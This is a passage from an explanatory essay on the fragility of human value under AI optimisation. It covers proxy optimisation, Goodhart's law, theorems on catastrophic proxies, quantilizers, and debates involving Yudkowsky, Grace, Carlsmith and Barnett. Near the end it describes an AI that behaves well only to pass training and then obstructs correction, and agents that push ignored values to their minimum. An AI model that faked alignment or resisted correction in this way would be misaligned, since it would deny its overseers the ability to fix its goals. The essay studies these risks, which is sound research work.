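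They illustrate the effect of several such mistakes with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03. The best future in a thousand scores 0.48, and about 1.5% of futures score at least half of that. If the value were instead the average of the five factors, about 69% of futures would score at least half as much as the best in a thousand.

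The model's result therefore depends on the factors being independent as well as on multiplying them. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be wiser about other things too. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, although no single factor would be better on average. Moorhouse noted that correlation can greatly improve the expected future in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), the summary he wrote with MacAskill under the username "finm".

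In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman drew a different conclusion from the idea that the factors multiply. If a great many factors must all go right, fixing one still leaves the future with a tiny fraction of the value it could have had, so efforts to improve the future would achieve the most in worlds where value is less fragile. MacAskill replied that this is true for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that someone might fix the last factor when society had got the others right. Shulman's argument is about where effort does the most good, so it could be correct even if value is extremely fragile.

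Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what is possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But this civilisation might have every human value, so its shortfall is not evidence that much is lost when a value is left out.

People who find that score absurd may prefer a view on which value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference, because humanity can affect so little of it that each extra galaxy still adds about as much value as the last. A low limit on humanity's own contribution would make near-best futures easier to reach, but the result then depends on how we count bad things. If good and bad things have separate limits, devoting even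 one part in 10²² of a universe-wide civilisation to bad things could remove half the achievable value. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, large amounts of bad are tolerable. But a million galaxies of good and a million of bad would cancel out, and adding a single common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great.

A commenter, OscarD, suggested avoiding this last problem by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. One more happy planet would then barely change the result. MacAskill agreed that this works and said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind. But he objected that it would probably imply that early human extinction would be good, since the view limits how good the future can be but not how bad.

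This argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the objections to each view it rejects. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources also have strange consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, on such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reader who finds that harder to believe than the rejected views can reasonably keep the original intuition.

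Even if they are right, people may still reach a near-best future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse also warns against imagining that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best would be barren, since even our own world without its suffering might be worth no more. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that the future would contain almost nothing of worth.

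### Why an ignored feature falls to its minimum

Beauty might not survive an agent that ignores it, even though the agent has no reason to destroy it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain why.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound. True utility U rises with every feature, but the features compete for limited resources. To represent this, a cost function C also rises with every feature, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. The agent maximises a proxy that rises with some features and doesn't depend on the others. The philosopher Sven Neth calls this a subset proxy, as opposed to one that includes every feature but gives them the wrong weights.

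Suppose the agent settled on a state in which some ignored feature was still above its minimum. Reducing that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which the agent could use to raise a feature the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the agent had not yet maximised it. The same reasoning applies to every ignored feature, so all of them must be at their minimum in any state where the agent settles.

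Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. Each of the four gets a score, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The best result for the designers is 5 on each, a total of 20. If no score can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 on each of the first two and zero on the others, a total of 14.1, so the designers lose 29% of the achievable value.

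The proof assumes that every feature uses up resources the agent could use for something it counts. In reality, some features help produce what the agent counts. If happy people need friends, an agent that maximises happiness will leave them some friendships. The commenter made the same objection about boredom, that a missing value may return because it is useful. Yudkowsky's answer applies here too, since a powerful enough agent may find a way to make people happy that takes fewer resources and doesn't require friends.

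### When maximising a proxy does harm

Driving a feature to its minimum is bad only in some cases. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines which, starting with a small example. In the example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, so true utility is x + y. Neither x nor y can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises x alone.

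| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first row is the best possible state and the last is where the agent ends up. The agent gives up the last whole unit of beauty for only 0.08 of happiness. If the world started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, people would end up worse off than before. If it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4, they would end up slightly better off, even though the agent had eliminated beauty.

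Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for harm that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every number u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. They proved that, under this condition, maximising any subset proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some ignored feature can fall low enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the agent would accept that to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would drop to −5.68. This happens even though true utility in the example is just the sum of happiness and beauty.

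Neth thinks Compactness is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. His example satisfies it, yet people who start at (2, 2) benefit. He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that cannot fall below some fixed value. For example, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) ranks all states exactly as x + y does, but it never falls below zero. Every state is then worth at least zero, even those with a beauty of minus a billion, so the set extends forever and Compactness fails. The agent would still end up in the same poor state, so surely a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

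He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one ignored feature above its minimum, in which case maximising the proxy never leads to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state includes plenty of beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts at (3, 3), but not if it starts at (2, 2).

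These conditions also assume less about value. We need to know only which states are best to apply Minimal Balance, and only which states are better than others to apply Actual Balance. People who doubt that anyone can measure goodness on a numerical scale could accept both conditions.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming what Neth wants to show. The earlier proof establishes that the agent will minimise the ignored features, and Actual Balance states that this would be worse than the present. Neth defends it by suggesting that the world is already fairly well balanced and that some of the features we can't measure matter a great deal. This is plausible for consciousness, since few people would exchange the present world for one in which nobody felt anything. Yudkowsky would say the condition also holds for novelty, but a hedonist would disagree. People who now live in misery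 might also gain from an agent that cared only about their happiness. So the mathematics can show how an ignored value disappears, but we still have to judge how much that matters.

The results also describe only where the agent ends up, not how soon it gets there. Neth accepts that maximising a proxy often helps at first. For example, a university department that counts publications may do better research for a while, before its members start publishing the same paper several times.

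### Keeping ignored features as they are

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete proxy can be harmless if the agent leaves the ignored features unchanged. In Neth's example, an agent that started with happiness and beauty both at 3 and had to keep beauty there could raise happiness to 3.58, for a true utility of 6.58, almost the best possible. If both started at 2, the same rule would give a true utility of 6, instead of the 4.25 the agent gets by sacrificing beauty. The agent avoids most of the harm of ignoring beauty without knowing what beauty is worth.

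People usually leave a feature out because they can't measure it or haven't thought of it, and it is hard to keep a feature constant without measuring it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this practical difficulty. They also consider letting people revise the proxy as the world changes, but Neth objects that choosing each new proxy would require knowing how much every feature currently matters.

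He prefers to let the agent pursue the best available proxy and stop it when things start to get worse. This requires much less knowledge, but people have to notice the decline in time, which they may not do if the effects are delayed or have other causes. The agent must also let them switch it off.

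## What is lost when every value is included but slightly wrong

An agent might care about everything people value but weigh some of it slightly wrongly, or get a detail wrong. Yudkowsky thinks this could be as bad as leaving a value out. He argues that small changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness would make what an AI builds from it worth much less. His best-known examples don't establish this, because in each one the agent lacks a whole value, such as boredom or consciousness.

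### Why the highest scores are suspect

The main argument for this stronger claim comes from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get fairly good players but miss some better ones. It can correct for this because it knows roughly how much height matters.

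In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Taller people are usually better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. This failure is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range contain no sign of it.

Carlsmith thinks extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility. Slightly wrong values may agree well with the true ones among familiar options. A powerful agent searches a far larger space, where the two stop agreeing, so a top score by the wrong values carries no information about true value. We should then expect the chosen future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless. Carlsmith adds that the argument is not conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and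 why the two stop agreeing.

An agent can end up with a worse plan by searching through more of them. For example, suppose the true values of its possible plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The agent rates almost every plan within 1 point of its true value, but it gives one plan in a million a score of 1,000, regardless of its true value. If it picks the best of a hundred plans, it will almost certainly find a very good one. If it picks the best of ten million, it will almost certainly choose an overrated plan, whose true value is 5 on average.

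The result depends on the errors being more extreme than the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that it depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to errors that depend on the goal. They write the proxy as M = G + D, where G is the goal and D is the error, and study how the average of G among options with M above a threshold m changes as m rises.

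If G and D both follow bell curves, the average of G approaches

(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of D and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this is 0.8m, so four-fifths of a very high score is real. Among the top options, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, yet the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. It needn't hold if the errors vary more than the goal and run against it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average is −0.25m, so harder selection makes things worse.

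If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, selection mostly picks options with large errors. When the errors are also independent of the goal, the goal stops improving, much as in Carlsmith's argument. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so the goal falls to its minimum. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the goal's average to a quarter.

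So extremal Goodhart is possible but not inevitable. Whether it applies to human values depends on how badly an agent could overrate the worst futures it might consider, and nobody has measured that.

### Optimisers and catastrophic proxies

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and three colleagues ask what a test of an agent's values must guarantee before people can safely let the agent optimise the world without limit. They avoid assumptions about tails.

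Let f(x) be the value humans give to a state x, and g(x) the value the agent gives it. An optimiser with power k uses g to turn a starting probability for each state into a new one. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

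A proxy is catastrophic if, as k goes to infinity, the expected value of f falls to the lowest level any state can have. It is partially catastrophic, at a level η below the best, if the expected value of f eventually stays at or below η. Both conditions must hold for every starting distribution and every optimiser. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal summary of the work, Cross compares this requirement to letting humans choose how the agent optimises, which should make catastrophe harder to prove.

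### One misjudged state

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and values run from 0 to 1. The test guarantees that the agent and the humans disagree on at most a certain fraction of the states, but it doesn't limit how much they disagree on those states.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight or turn. Turning wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

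| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four states correctly, but it ranks the crash highest. If it starts with equal probabilities for all four states and uses the Boltzmann optimiser, the chance of a crash rises from 25% to 70% at k = 10 and to 99% at k = 50.

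The same construction works in any finite world where humans value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect. If we copy the human values but change the value of the worst state to 1, the copy is wrong about only that state, but ranks it highest. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so a safe test would have to rule out even one mistake in a million. Someone who checked 1,000 settings at random would miss a single mistake 99.9% of the time.

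The requirement is looser if humans consider some states perfect. Suppose both trains going straight were worth 1. An agent that also valued this outcome at 1 would rate it equal to the crash, and some optimisers would choose it over the crash, so the proxy would not count as catastrophic. A catastrophic proxy must assign the wrong value to every perfect state as well as to a worst one. But part of this protection comes from the strict definition of catastrophe, since few people would trust a signalling system that was indifferent between a perfect result and a crash.

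These results are compatible with the rule that an agent loses at most 2ε if its ratings are never off by more than ε. The railway agent's ratings are rarely wrong, but its errors are as large as the whole scale, so the rule doesn't guarantee a small loss.

### A spike at the worst state

The second version treats the world as continuous, with each state given by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Human and agent values both vary without jumps and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The test draws states at random and guarantees that the agent's value differs from the human value by more than α with a probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy passes this test however small α and β are.

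The construction first trims the human values slightly at both ends, so that no state is rated exactly 0 or 1. It then adds a thin spike that reaches 1 at the worst state, and a thin dip to 0 somewhere else so that the function still covers the whole scale. Outside the spike and the dip, the resulting function differs from the human values by less than α.

Suppose the world is a single number x, human value is also x, and the test uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. We can make the agent's rating by trimming the human values to between 0.05 and 0.95, then adding a spike of width 0.003 at x = 0 and a dip of width 0.006 in the middle. The agent's rating is then within 0.05 of the human one for over 99% of states. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all states equally likely, expected human value changes roughly as follows.

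| Optimising power k | Expected human value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.00 |

At first the agent improves the world almost as much as an agent with exactly human values would, because the spike is too narrow to matter. Later, the spike's extra height outweighs its narrowness and the value collapses.

Cross and colleagues admit that their construction is "not particularly natural". They expect that under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with humanity. But in a world with many variables, a mistake can cover a wide range of each one and still escape notice. A region that covers half the range of each of 100 variables makes up less than one part in 10³⁰ of the whole space, so random testing would almost never find it.

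### Every value counted, at the wrong rates

The third version is closest to Yudkowsky's picture of a list of human values. Each state has a score for every attribute that people care about, and human value rises with each score. An agent's values are a tradeoff proxy if they also rise with each score but may trade one attribute for another at different rates than human values do. The agents in the previous section had subset proxies, which ignore some attributes.

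The Pareto frontier is the set of possible states in which one attribute can't be raised without lowering another. An agent with a tradeoff proxy always aims for this frontier, so it wastes nothing. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the scores are bounded, every point on the frontier is ranked highest under some tradeoff proxy. The worst such proxy therefore reduces human value to its lowest level on the frontier.

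In one thought experiment, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients for fewer meals or cheaper ingredients for more. At one extreme, it serves as many meals as possible and customers get no satisfaction. Some agents that sincerely care about satisfaction would choose this extreme because they care so much more about the number of meals.

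The outcome is usually not the worst possible state, since an empty restaurant that serves nobody would be worse. For a tradeoff proxy to be fully catastrophic, the frontier would have to include a state that every other state beats on at least one attribute, and Cross and colleagues think few realistic worlds have such a state.

This theorem supports the fragility thesis less than it may seem to, because it allows proxies whose weights are very wrong. Suppose human value is 2a + b, where a and b can't be negative and a² + b² can be at most 100. The best possible result is about 22.4.

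| What the agent maximises | Human value of the result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8a + 1.1b | 22.3 | under 0.5% |
| a + 2b | 17.9 | 20% |
| Almost entirely b | about 10 | about 55% |

The last row is close to the worst point on the frontier. In the first row, both weights are wrong by 10% and almost nothing is lost. When values are added together and each has a limited range, small errors in the weights can cause only a limited loss.

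A wrong formula can do much more harm. Suppose human value is a × b, so that each is worthless without the other, and a + b can be at most 10. The best result is 25, with 5 of each. An agent that maximises a + 1.01b will put everything into b, for a human value of zero. The agent values both at almost equal rates, but its formula treats one as a substitute for the other. If friendship and consciousness are related in this way, an agent could value both and still build a future with only one of them.

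Cross also suggests the attributes could be how well the world goes for each person. A tradeoff proxy would then assign positive value to each person doing well, but the frontier would include states in which one person gets nearly everything.

### From possible to likely

These theorems all show that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. To know that, we would need a probability for each set of values that training could give an agent.

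In *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, Cross shows that a simplicity prior, which makes values with shorter descriptions more likely, can make a catastrophe as likely or as unlikely as we choose, depending on the programming language we use for the descriptions. Although this prior is a natural choice, we can invent a language in which a one-bit program outputs a catastrophic proxy and every other program must begin with a long prefix. Each extra bit in the prefix roughly halves the probability of everything else. If the one-bit program outputs a harmless proxy instead, catastrophe becomes as unlikely as we want.

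The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for "do what humans value", for example, would make that goal short to describe. Cross suggests looking for a language in which whatever a real training method learns easily has a short description.

A commenter doubted that simplicity was the right starting point. Training uses a massive amount of data, so the values an agent learns could be about as complex as the data, and the commenter thought it would be unsafe to assume otherwise.

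A useful estimate would therefore have to cover how often actual training methods produce agents that badly overrate some terrible state, and whether those agents could find and reach it. The second part matters because an optimising agent seeks the states it rates highest, so it could be right about nearly everything and still act on its one great mistake. But a terrible state does no harm if the agent overrates it and still prefers something else.

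Cross also concedes that the worst proxies would fail a stricter test, one that required the agent's rating to be close to the human one in every state. But Cross doubts that anyone could carry out such a test, because a change in one tiny region can turn a pass into a fail.

### Stopping short of the maximum

The theorems assume that the agent keeps concentrating on the states it rates highest, so their conclusion need not hold for an agent that deliberately stops short of doing so. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It then ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

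Choosing from the top 10% can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was before. If γ(x) is the original probability of action x and c(x) is its hidden cost, which can't be negative, then

expected cost ≤ 10 × Σ γ(x)c(x).

The bound on a quantilizer's risk of causing a disaster holds however badly people specified its goal. If one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of those actions has at most a one in 100,000 chance of causing one. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is one in 10,000.

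In the example with the spike, an agent that picked at random from its top 10% of states would get a human value of about 0.95. It would land on the spike only about 0.3% of the time, while a maximiser would almost certainly land there. According to a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, this method, quantilizing, is the only way to guarantee that the harm is no more than a given multiple of the original when nothing is known about the true goal.

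How safe the guarantee makes the agent depends on the original distribution. If the railway agent started with all four settings equally likely and chose from the top quarter, it would always crash the trains. It would be much safer if it started from the choices of human signallers, who almost never cause a crash on purpose.

Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If harm requires a particular series of six actions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions each time could make that series up to a million times as likely. The commenter's example is an agent that trades stocks every day. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

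People disagree about how hard it would be to build a quantilizer. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training one an open problem. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought that a language model could approximate one today by generating many possible actions and choosing at random from the best, though one of them expected it to perform too poorly to be useful. The method limits performance because a quantilizer can't distinguish a brilliant plan that hardly any human would think of from a disastrous one, so it won't choose the brilliant plan.

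### What fragility is relative to

Alex Turner thinks people often argue past each other about whether value is fragile because the question is incomplete. He describes fragility as how much the outcome changes, by human standards, when someone changes part of the system that produces it. The question therefore has to specify which error we mean, how the agent will act on its values, and which outcome we are judging.

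Changing a maximiser's utility function is different from changing the training of an agent that learns its values, and the same error will have a larger effect in a maximiser than in a quantilizer. The effect also depends on the system's surroundings. Turner thinks errors in training recommender systems would have done less damage if the systems had arrived in a society that already managed such technology well.

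Another researcher wanted to separate the question about values from predictions about AI. He suggested treating an agent's circumstances as limits on which states it can reach, then asking which errors would still lead it to a good state. He pointed out that whether an error is small also depends on who is measuring. Two futures that seem almost the same to a person might be far apart in a neural network's concepts, or vice versa.

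Turner's question helps explain how careful people can reach opposite conclusions and each be right about the case they have in mind. Someone who imagines a 10% error in one weight will expect a slightly worse future, while someone who imagines one badly overrated state and an agent that searches everywhere will expect to lose everything.

### Whether people are fragile relative to one another

The argument from extremal Goodhart is not specific to machines, so Carlsmith defines fragility for any two sets of values that differ at least slightly. Value is fragile if a future intensely optimised for one set is quite low in value according to the other. This applies in both directions, so if value is fragile, humans would dislike the AI's ideal future and the AI would dislike the humans' ideal future.

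The definition also applies to differences between two people's values. Carlsmith has friends who would fill the universe with bliss, or who see nothing wrong with experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standards, those friends would destroy nearly everything of value. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might regard each other's futures as worthless. Carlsmith also imagines someone who distrusts their own future self because reading a book or falling in love could change their values a little. That person would have to conclude that the future will be good only if they take control of it now.

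Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion, but it follows from the same premises unless the differences among humans are relevantly unlike those between humans and machines. One possible distinction is that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Human agreement today is weak evidence because people have only had to agree about ordinary cases. Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split toward opposite ends. Utilitarians and religious believers both think people should give to charity, but with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats and the believer with hymns.

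Still, Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better than a machine that makes paperclips. If he is right, either small differences in values are not always disastrous or people's values differ less than they appear to.

The symmetry also has exceptions. Somebody who cares only about preventing suffering would be content with a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. But that person's ideal universe might be empty, and an empty universe would be worthless to a paperclip maximiser. In general, people who would be satisfied with most possible futures lose little if the future is shaped by someone else's values.

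### Values that can share a universe

Different values conflict only when they compete for something. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both get what they want if everything becomes a red cube. They conflict only if there isn't enough energy to both paint and reshape everything.

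Conflict also matters less if values are easy to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and a person who controls r of them achieves r/(r + 1) of everything they could want. Someone who controls all 1,000 achieves 99.9%. If a hundred people divide them equally, each gets ten galaxies and still achieves 91%. If value instead rises in proportion to the number of galaxies, each person achieves only 1%.

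An easily satisfied ruler isn't necessarily safe. It may already have 99% of what it wants and still take the remaining galaxies for the last 1%. Easily satisfied values help because a ruler that holds them gives up little by sharing. People may also be harder to satisfy than this example assumes. Wei Dai suspected that a few human desires never stop absorbing resources, and one such desire would be enough to restore the conflict.

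An agent could also care directly about whether others get what they want. Suppose Ann's own satisfaction rises in proportion to her share of the 1,000 galaxies, and she gives Ben's satisfaction a tenth of the weight of her own. Ben is easily satisfied, in the way just described. Ann does best by giving him nine galaxies, which lowers her own satisfaction by less than 1% and gives Ben 90% of everything he could want. A little kindness can therefore prevent most of the loss, provided Ann knows what Ben wants. If she is slightly wrong about that, the original problem still applies to his nine galaxies.

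Agreements can partly substitute for kindness. Carlsmith observes that people have always lived with others whose values differ from their own, relying partly on shared norms but also on laws, incentives and the fact that nobody could take over everything. On this view, much of the danger depends on assuming a single agent with unlimited power, so the problem is about the balance of power as well as values.

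But dividing power protects only those who have some. A universe shared by a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser is hardly better for humans than one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to be so much stronger than people that they could make agreements with one another and leave humans out. To protect humans, an agreement would have to be made while they still had something to offer and remain binding after they no longer did.

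A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disputed the idea that every newcomer with different values makes a person worse off. Ordinary population growth adds people whose values differ from ours and reduces each person's share of power. But the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. He thought adding AIs with roughly human abilities might also leave people no worse off, unless the AIs were warlike or formed a natural alliance against people.

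## Whether learning and correction make small errors survivable

The theorems about bad proxies assume an agent that optimises without limit and never changes its values. Yudkowsky's examples also assume that somebody wrote those values down and forgot one. In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned both assumptions in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She accepted that an AI's values would never match human values exactly, but she wasn't convinced that the mismatch would ruin the world.

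### Values learned from examples

Grace compares forgetting to mention consciousness with describing a face and forgetting to say that it has nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on photographs rarely makes that mistake. Its faces may look slightly wrong, but they have nostrils because the faces in the photographs do. She expects a system that learned about human flourishing from many scenarios to be slightly wrong in a similar way, and to lose much less than one that lacked a whole value.

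She also thinks writing values down by hand might work better than the familiar examples of failure suggest, because those examples come from an author who spends an hour imagining what a careless person would forget. A hundred people working on the description for a hundred years might get quite close, though she doesn't know how close.

The main objection is that a system that generates faces produces typical examples, while an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring one. One commenter proposed finding the image that a network rates as most like a cat and checking whether it looks like a cat to us. When researchers search for such images without restrictions, they usually get noise and fine repeating patterns. They get recognisable pictures by limiting the search to images that resemble natural ones, much as a quantilizer limits itself to ordinary actions. Grace's comparison is therefore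 most reassuring about an AI that stays close to the examples it learned from.

Another commenter answered that photographs are a poor way to learn about the world, and that a system would form concepts more like ours if it could also touch things, hear them and see what happened when it moved them. His critic agreed that such a system might share our concept of a tree, but doubted that the same would be true of values, and asked how anyone could check. An engineer planning the largest bridge in history would want to simulate the design, even if smaller bridges of the same kind had all stayed up.

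Grace and the critic were partly addressing different questions, since Grace had asked how badly things were likely to go and the critic asked what would justify confidence beforehand. A learned description of human values could turn out to be good enough even if nobody could have known that in advance.

### Correction against drift

Grace also argues that if one AI suddenly took over the world, its mistakes would be permanent. But AI systems might take over parts of the economy and government gradually, while people kept changing them, moving them to other roles and building new ones. She thinks the outcome would then depend on how fast people corrected errors compared with how fast AI's influence grew.

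A simple model shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that new systems add 2 units of error each year, and that people remove a fifth of whatever error existed at the start of the year. The error then follows

eₜ₊₁ = 0.8eₜ + 2,

and settles at 10 units wherever it starts. If people removed only a twentieth each year, it would settle at 40. Now suppose that the existing error grows by 30% a year, because influential systems shape their successors, while people remove 20%. The error then grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. Slow correction can contain a steady drift, but it can't contain errors that multiply faster than people remove them.

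Grace points out that most people's aims already differ slightly from broad human values, and a few people's differ a lot. Firms, competition and politics also push towards results that few people want, while laws, social pressure and individual campaigners push back. She already finds this alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse, and it might even help. If the AI's values eventually became permanent, they might by then be good enough to produce what we would call a wonderful utopia, though not the best one possible.

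A weakness of the comparison with firms and states is that they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, so people can resist them by refusing to take part. An economy run mostly by machines would depend on people much less, so refusal might stop working as a means of correction when it was most needed.

Correction also requires that people can see the error. One commenter thought Grace's argument mostly worked for an AI that had honestly learned a slightly wrong goal, but not for one that behaved well only to get through its training. Training no longer pushes such an AI's real goal towards the intended one, so its goal could be completely wrong, and the AI might also obstruct attempts to change it.

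Another commenter was more hopeful, and argued that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic or irreversible. People could then correct its other mistakes, even if it became powerful very quickly. On this view, designers need to get this value right first. But the AI would still have to know what counts as asking properly and what counts as manipulating someone into agreeing.

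A third commenter thought that AI could improve on present institutions and still be a kind of disaster, because its arrival might be humanity's last good chance to get values right, and any remaining errors could last forever. A future with a few permanent errors could be far better than the present but far worse than the best future within reach, so how much this should worry us depends on which we compare it with.

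### What language models show about specifying values

Grace wrote before chatbots could discuss ethics sensibly. By 2023 they could, and Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this was evidence against older claims about how hard values are to specify. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, usually gave reasonable answers to moral questions and did what its users meant, even when their words allowed other readings.

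Barnett was mainly criticizing MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described a scene from the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI, because Mickey's instruction had left out other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at a task like that.

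He said that he meant more than understanding, because an AI could understand human values and still be of no use to programmers if it lied about them or said nothing. GPT-4 states its judgements openly, so programmers could ask it, or a successor, how good an outcome is, and use the answers as a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.

According to Barnett, MIRI's writers replied that he had misunderstood the argument. They said they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and thought the hard part was making it care about those values. Yudkowsky says much the same in his later note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

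Barnett answered that they had described both parts as hard. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". The slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" comes from an essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI. Barnett pointed out that the genie in that essay cares a great deal about the function its programmers wrote but ignores their intentions. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

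These quotations support Barnett's account of the history, but MIRI had never claimed that values were impossible to learn. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI observed that nobody could write a rule for recognising cats, though a machine could learn one from examples, and suggested learning human values the same way. Grace makes nearly the same point about faces. MIRI added that a machine that understood the intended goal would still need a reason to pursue it, since people know why sex evolved and use contraception anyway.

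Whether a machine can represent human values and whether it will pursue them are separate questions, and GPT-4's moral judgement is evidence mainly about the first. Barnett said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values. When he restated his argument a year later, he put more weight on how language models behave. He said that many people around 2015 had imagined an AI that would follow a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users intend. This behaviour is some evidence on the second question, at least for systems with limited power.

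Even on the first question, the evidence comes from ordinary cases. A function that matches people's judgements about lying and theft could still give a very high score to some terrible future on which nobody has tested it. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and he notes, fairly, that Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements its reader would make. But nobody has given an ordinary person's judgements to an unlimited optimiser either, and they might also fail.

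### What a large network shows about complexity

If a network can represent human values, its size sets an upper limit on their complexity. Let V′ be human values as the network reproduces them, N the network and q the question that gets it to state a judgement. Then

K(V′) ≤ |N| + |q| + c,

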